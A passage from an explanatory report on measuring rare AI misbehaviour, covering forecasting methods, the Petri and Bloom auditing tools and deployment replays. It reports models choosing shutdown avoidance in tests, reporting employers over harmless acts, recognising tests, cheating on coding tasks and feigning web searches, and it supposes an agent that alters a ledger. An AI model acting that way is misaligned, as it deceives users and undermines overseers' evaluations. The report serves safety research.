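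Mistakes by the model that reads the transcripts become serious at these rates. If it wrongly reports tampering in one of every 200 honest runs, then among 2,995 runs it would flag about 15 honest ones, along with an average of three real cases. A person has to read every flagged transcript before the researcher can say that the action occurs at all. Someone also has to read a sample of the unflagged transcripts to find out what the model misses.

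### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. Instead of recording whether a query produced the behaviour, they measured the probability that it would, which can be well above zero even when no single response shows anything wrong. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If *p* is the probability for the worst query among *n*, their method assumes that:

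−ln *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

Fitting a line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test gives the constants *C* and *k*, and extending the line gives a forecast for a larger *n*. The justification is a result in the statistics of extremes that the upper tails of many different distributions come to resemble one of a few standard shapes.

Suppose the researcher measures the agent's chance, *p*, of choosing to alter the ledger in 1,000 narrated scenarios. The worst in a hundred has a chance of 1% and the worst in a thousand 5%, so −ln *p* falls from 4.6 to 3.0, about a third. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of scenarios, the worst in 10,000 will have a chance of about 14% and the worst in 100,000 about 28%.

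Ten runs per scenario are too few to measure a 1% chance. With 500 narrated runs each, the 1,000 scenarios would cost $5,900. If the developer provides the scores the model uses to choose each word, one run per scenario is enough and the cost falls to $910. Jones and colleagues mostly used such scores when they tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and large misses raised the average error, on a logarithmic scale, to a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries did worse and usually underestimated the risk.

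Another of their experiments is closer to the accounting case. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about actions such as avoiding a shutdown, under up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The forecast probability for the worst instructions was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A developer needs the forecast most when no instructions in the small test have made the bad option the model's more likely choice. In those cases the forecast's advantage was much smaller, with an error of 14 points compared with 18.

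Jones and colleagues point out that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations. The method can therefore extend a sample of the choices a model describes without showing whether the model would act the same way. It also assumes that later queries resemble earlier ones, and they tested it only on increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries. That assumption might not hold if a design firm moved its agent from monthly invoices to payroll, because the kind of situation would change as well as the number.

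Later work has estimated much smaller probabilities in much simpler systems. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated chances between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion that a small model would produce a particular word or word fragment next. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, can make up a one-in-a-million event. It starts from many examples of the model's internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. The best-performing method depended on whether they penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The models had at most four layers and the target was a single fragment, so nobody can yet use this to estimate how often an agent will alter a ledger after dozens of steps.

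Another approach is to search for the kind of situation that causes the failure. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, look for categories of user request, described in ordinary language, that lead a model to break its guidelines. If the search showed that the accounting agent fails in a category such as "the owner will review the books tomorrow", a developer would know where to add a safeguard, but not how often the situation arises.

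### Automated auditing tools

Several laboratories now automate the search. In Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), the researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed, and a language model acts as the auditor. The auditor invents the setting, plays the users and the tools, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A second model scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, and the researcher reads the transcripts with the most interesting scores. Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

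Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, released a companion tool that starts from one behaviour and writes many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. The published studies with these tools favour variety over repeats:

| | Scenarios | Runs per model | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, October 2025 | 111 seeds | 555 | Transcripts picked by score |
| Petri 2.0, January 2026 | 181 seeds | 362 | Selected transcripts |
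| Bloom, December 2025 | 100 per behaviour | 300 per behaviour | 40 transcripts, scored by hand |

Petri ran each seed once with each of five auditing models in the first study and each of two in the second. Runs from one seed share a premise, so 555 transcripts carry less information than 555 unrelated scenarios would.

All of these runs are simulated, and the checks concern the scoring. Anthropic compared Bloom's scores with human scores and found a rank correlation of 0.86 when Claude Opus 4.1 was the judge, but only 0.47 with GPT-5. Bloom also distinguished deliberately altered models from ordinary ones for nine out of ten odd behaviours, and in the tenth case the ordinary model behaved much the same way as the altered one. These results are good reasons to trust Bloom to detect a behaviour in a transcript, but they are not evidence that the behaviour would be as common with a real client.

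The rates have no natural meaning outside the test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could bring out a behaviour, a number it calls largely arbitrary. Bloom's scenarios are designed to elicit the behaviour, so they resemble the flagged group in the ledger example, with no unflagged group for comparison. Anthropic found that the measured rate rose when it discarded Bloom runs that were unrealistic or in which the model suspected a test. Discarding these runs may improve the test, but it also changes which situations the rate describes.

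Such tools can raise false alarms about a model's judgment. In the first Petri study, models given broad powers sometimes tried to report their employer for things that the scenario made plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly responding to narrative cues. An accounting agent might likewise treat a ledger correction as a cover-up because the scenario reads like a thriller. Re-running the scenario with more mundane details would reveal this.

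Making the audits more realistic has had mixed effects on what they find. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a model that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Together these changes cut signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. Rates of misbehaviour mostly stayed similar, but several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, probably because some failed to notice temptations that now came later and among duller material, much like the accounting agent that never opens the invoice. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and program code. Audits then looked more real than actual use in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly.

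### Replaying real use

A developer with an earlier model in use can take scenarios from its records. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) collected conversations between users and an existing model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Once the new model was in use, the researchers graded its real conversations in the same way and compared the results. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

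Across 60 forecasts, the predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that could be compared, the forecasts were right in 12 of 13 cases, while a standard test made of prompts that had caused trouble before was right in 7. The difficult prompts were thus a poor guide to ordinary use, even though they came from real users.

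Williams and colleagues tested the forecasts for GPT-5.4 against a harder baseline, the simple assumption that every rate would stay as it was for the previous model. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real results. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better overall. It did better where the rate had changed by at least half, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about, and was closer in 8 of those 11 cases.

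The largest forecasting error involved a model that used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the situations were real, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Unrealistic surroundings caused more error than imperfect coverage of scenarios, even with hundreds of thousands of real conversations to draw on.

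Replays are harder for a model to recognise as tests than conventional tests are. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort transcripts, it labelled 99 to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replays. The approach becomes difficult when the model uses tools, since a new agent may request a file that the old one never opened. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. They had a language model simulate the tools and gave it the original record, a copy of the code from that moment, a collection of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model, shown a real and a simulated continuation, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, where a perfect imitation would give 50%. When the simulator lacked these resources, the rate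 was 11.6%.

The same grader scored both the replays and the real conversations, which is one weakness of the check against real use. If the grader misses a subtle form of dishonesty in the replays, it will miss it in the real conversations too, and the forecast will still look accurate.

Researchers outside the large developers can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 when based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private data. But public chats contain few ledgers, so the design firm would do better to keep records of its own past month-ends and replay them, up to the moment the invoice is opened, before letting a new agent take over.

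Even at this scale, tests are likely to miss very rare actions. With a sample of about 700,000 real conversations, Williams and colleagues claimed they could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. A count of zero for a single behaviour would support a far lower limit, but they required ten occurrences before assuming that their audit would notice a new pattern, and they allowed for up to ten patterns at once. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failure is likelier and then correcting for this. The ledger uses the same weighting, which requires that every kind of conversation have some chance of selection.
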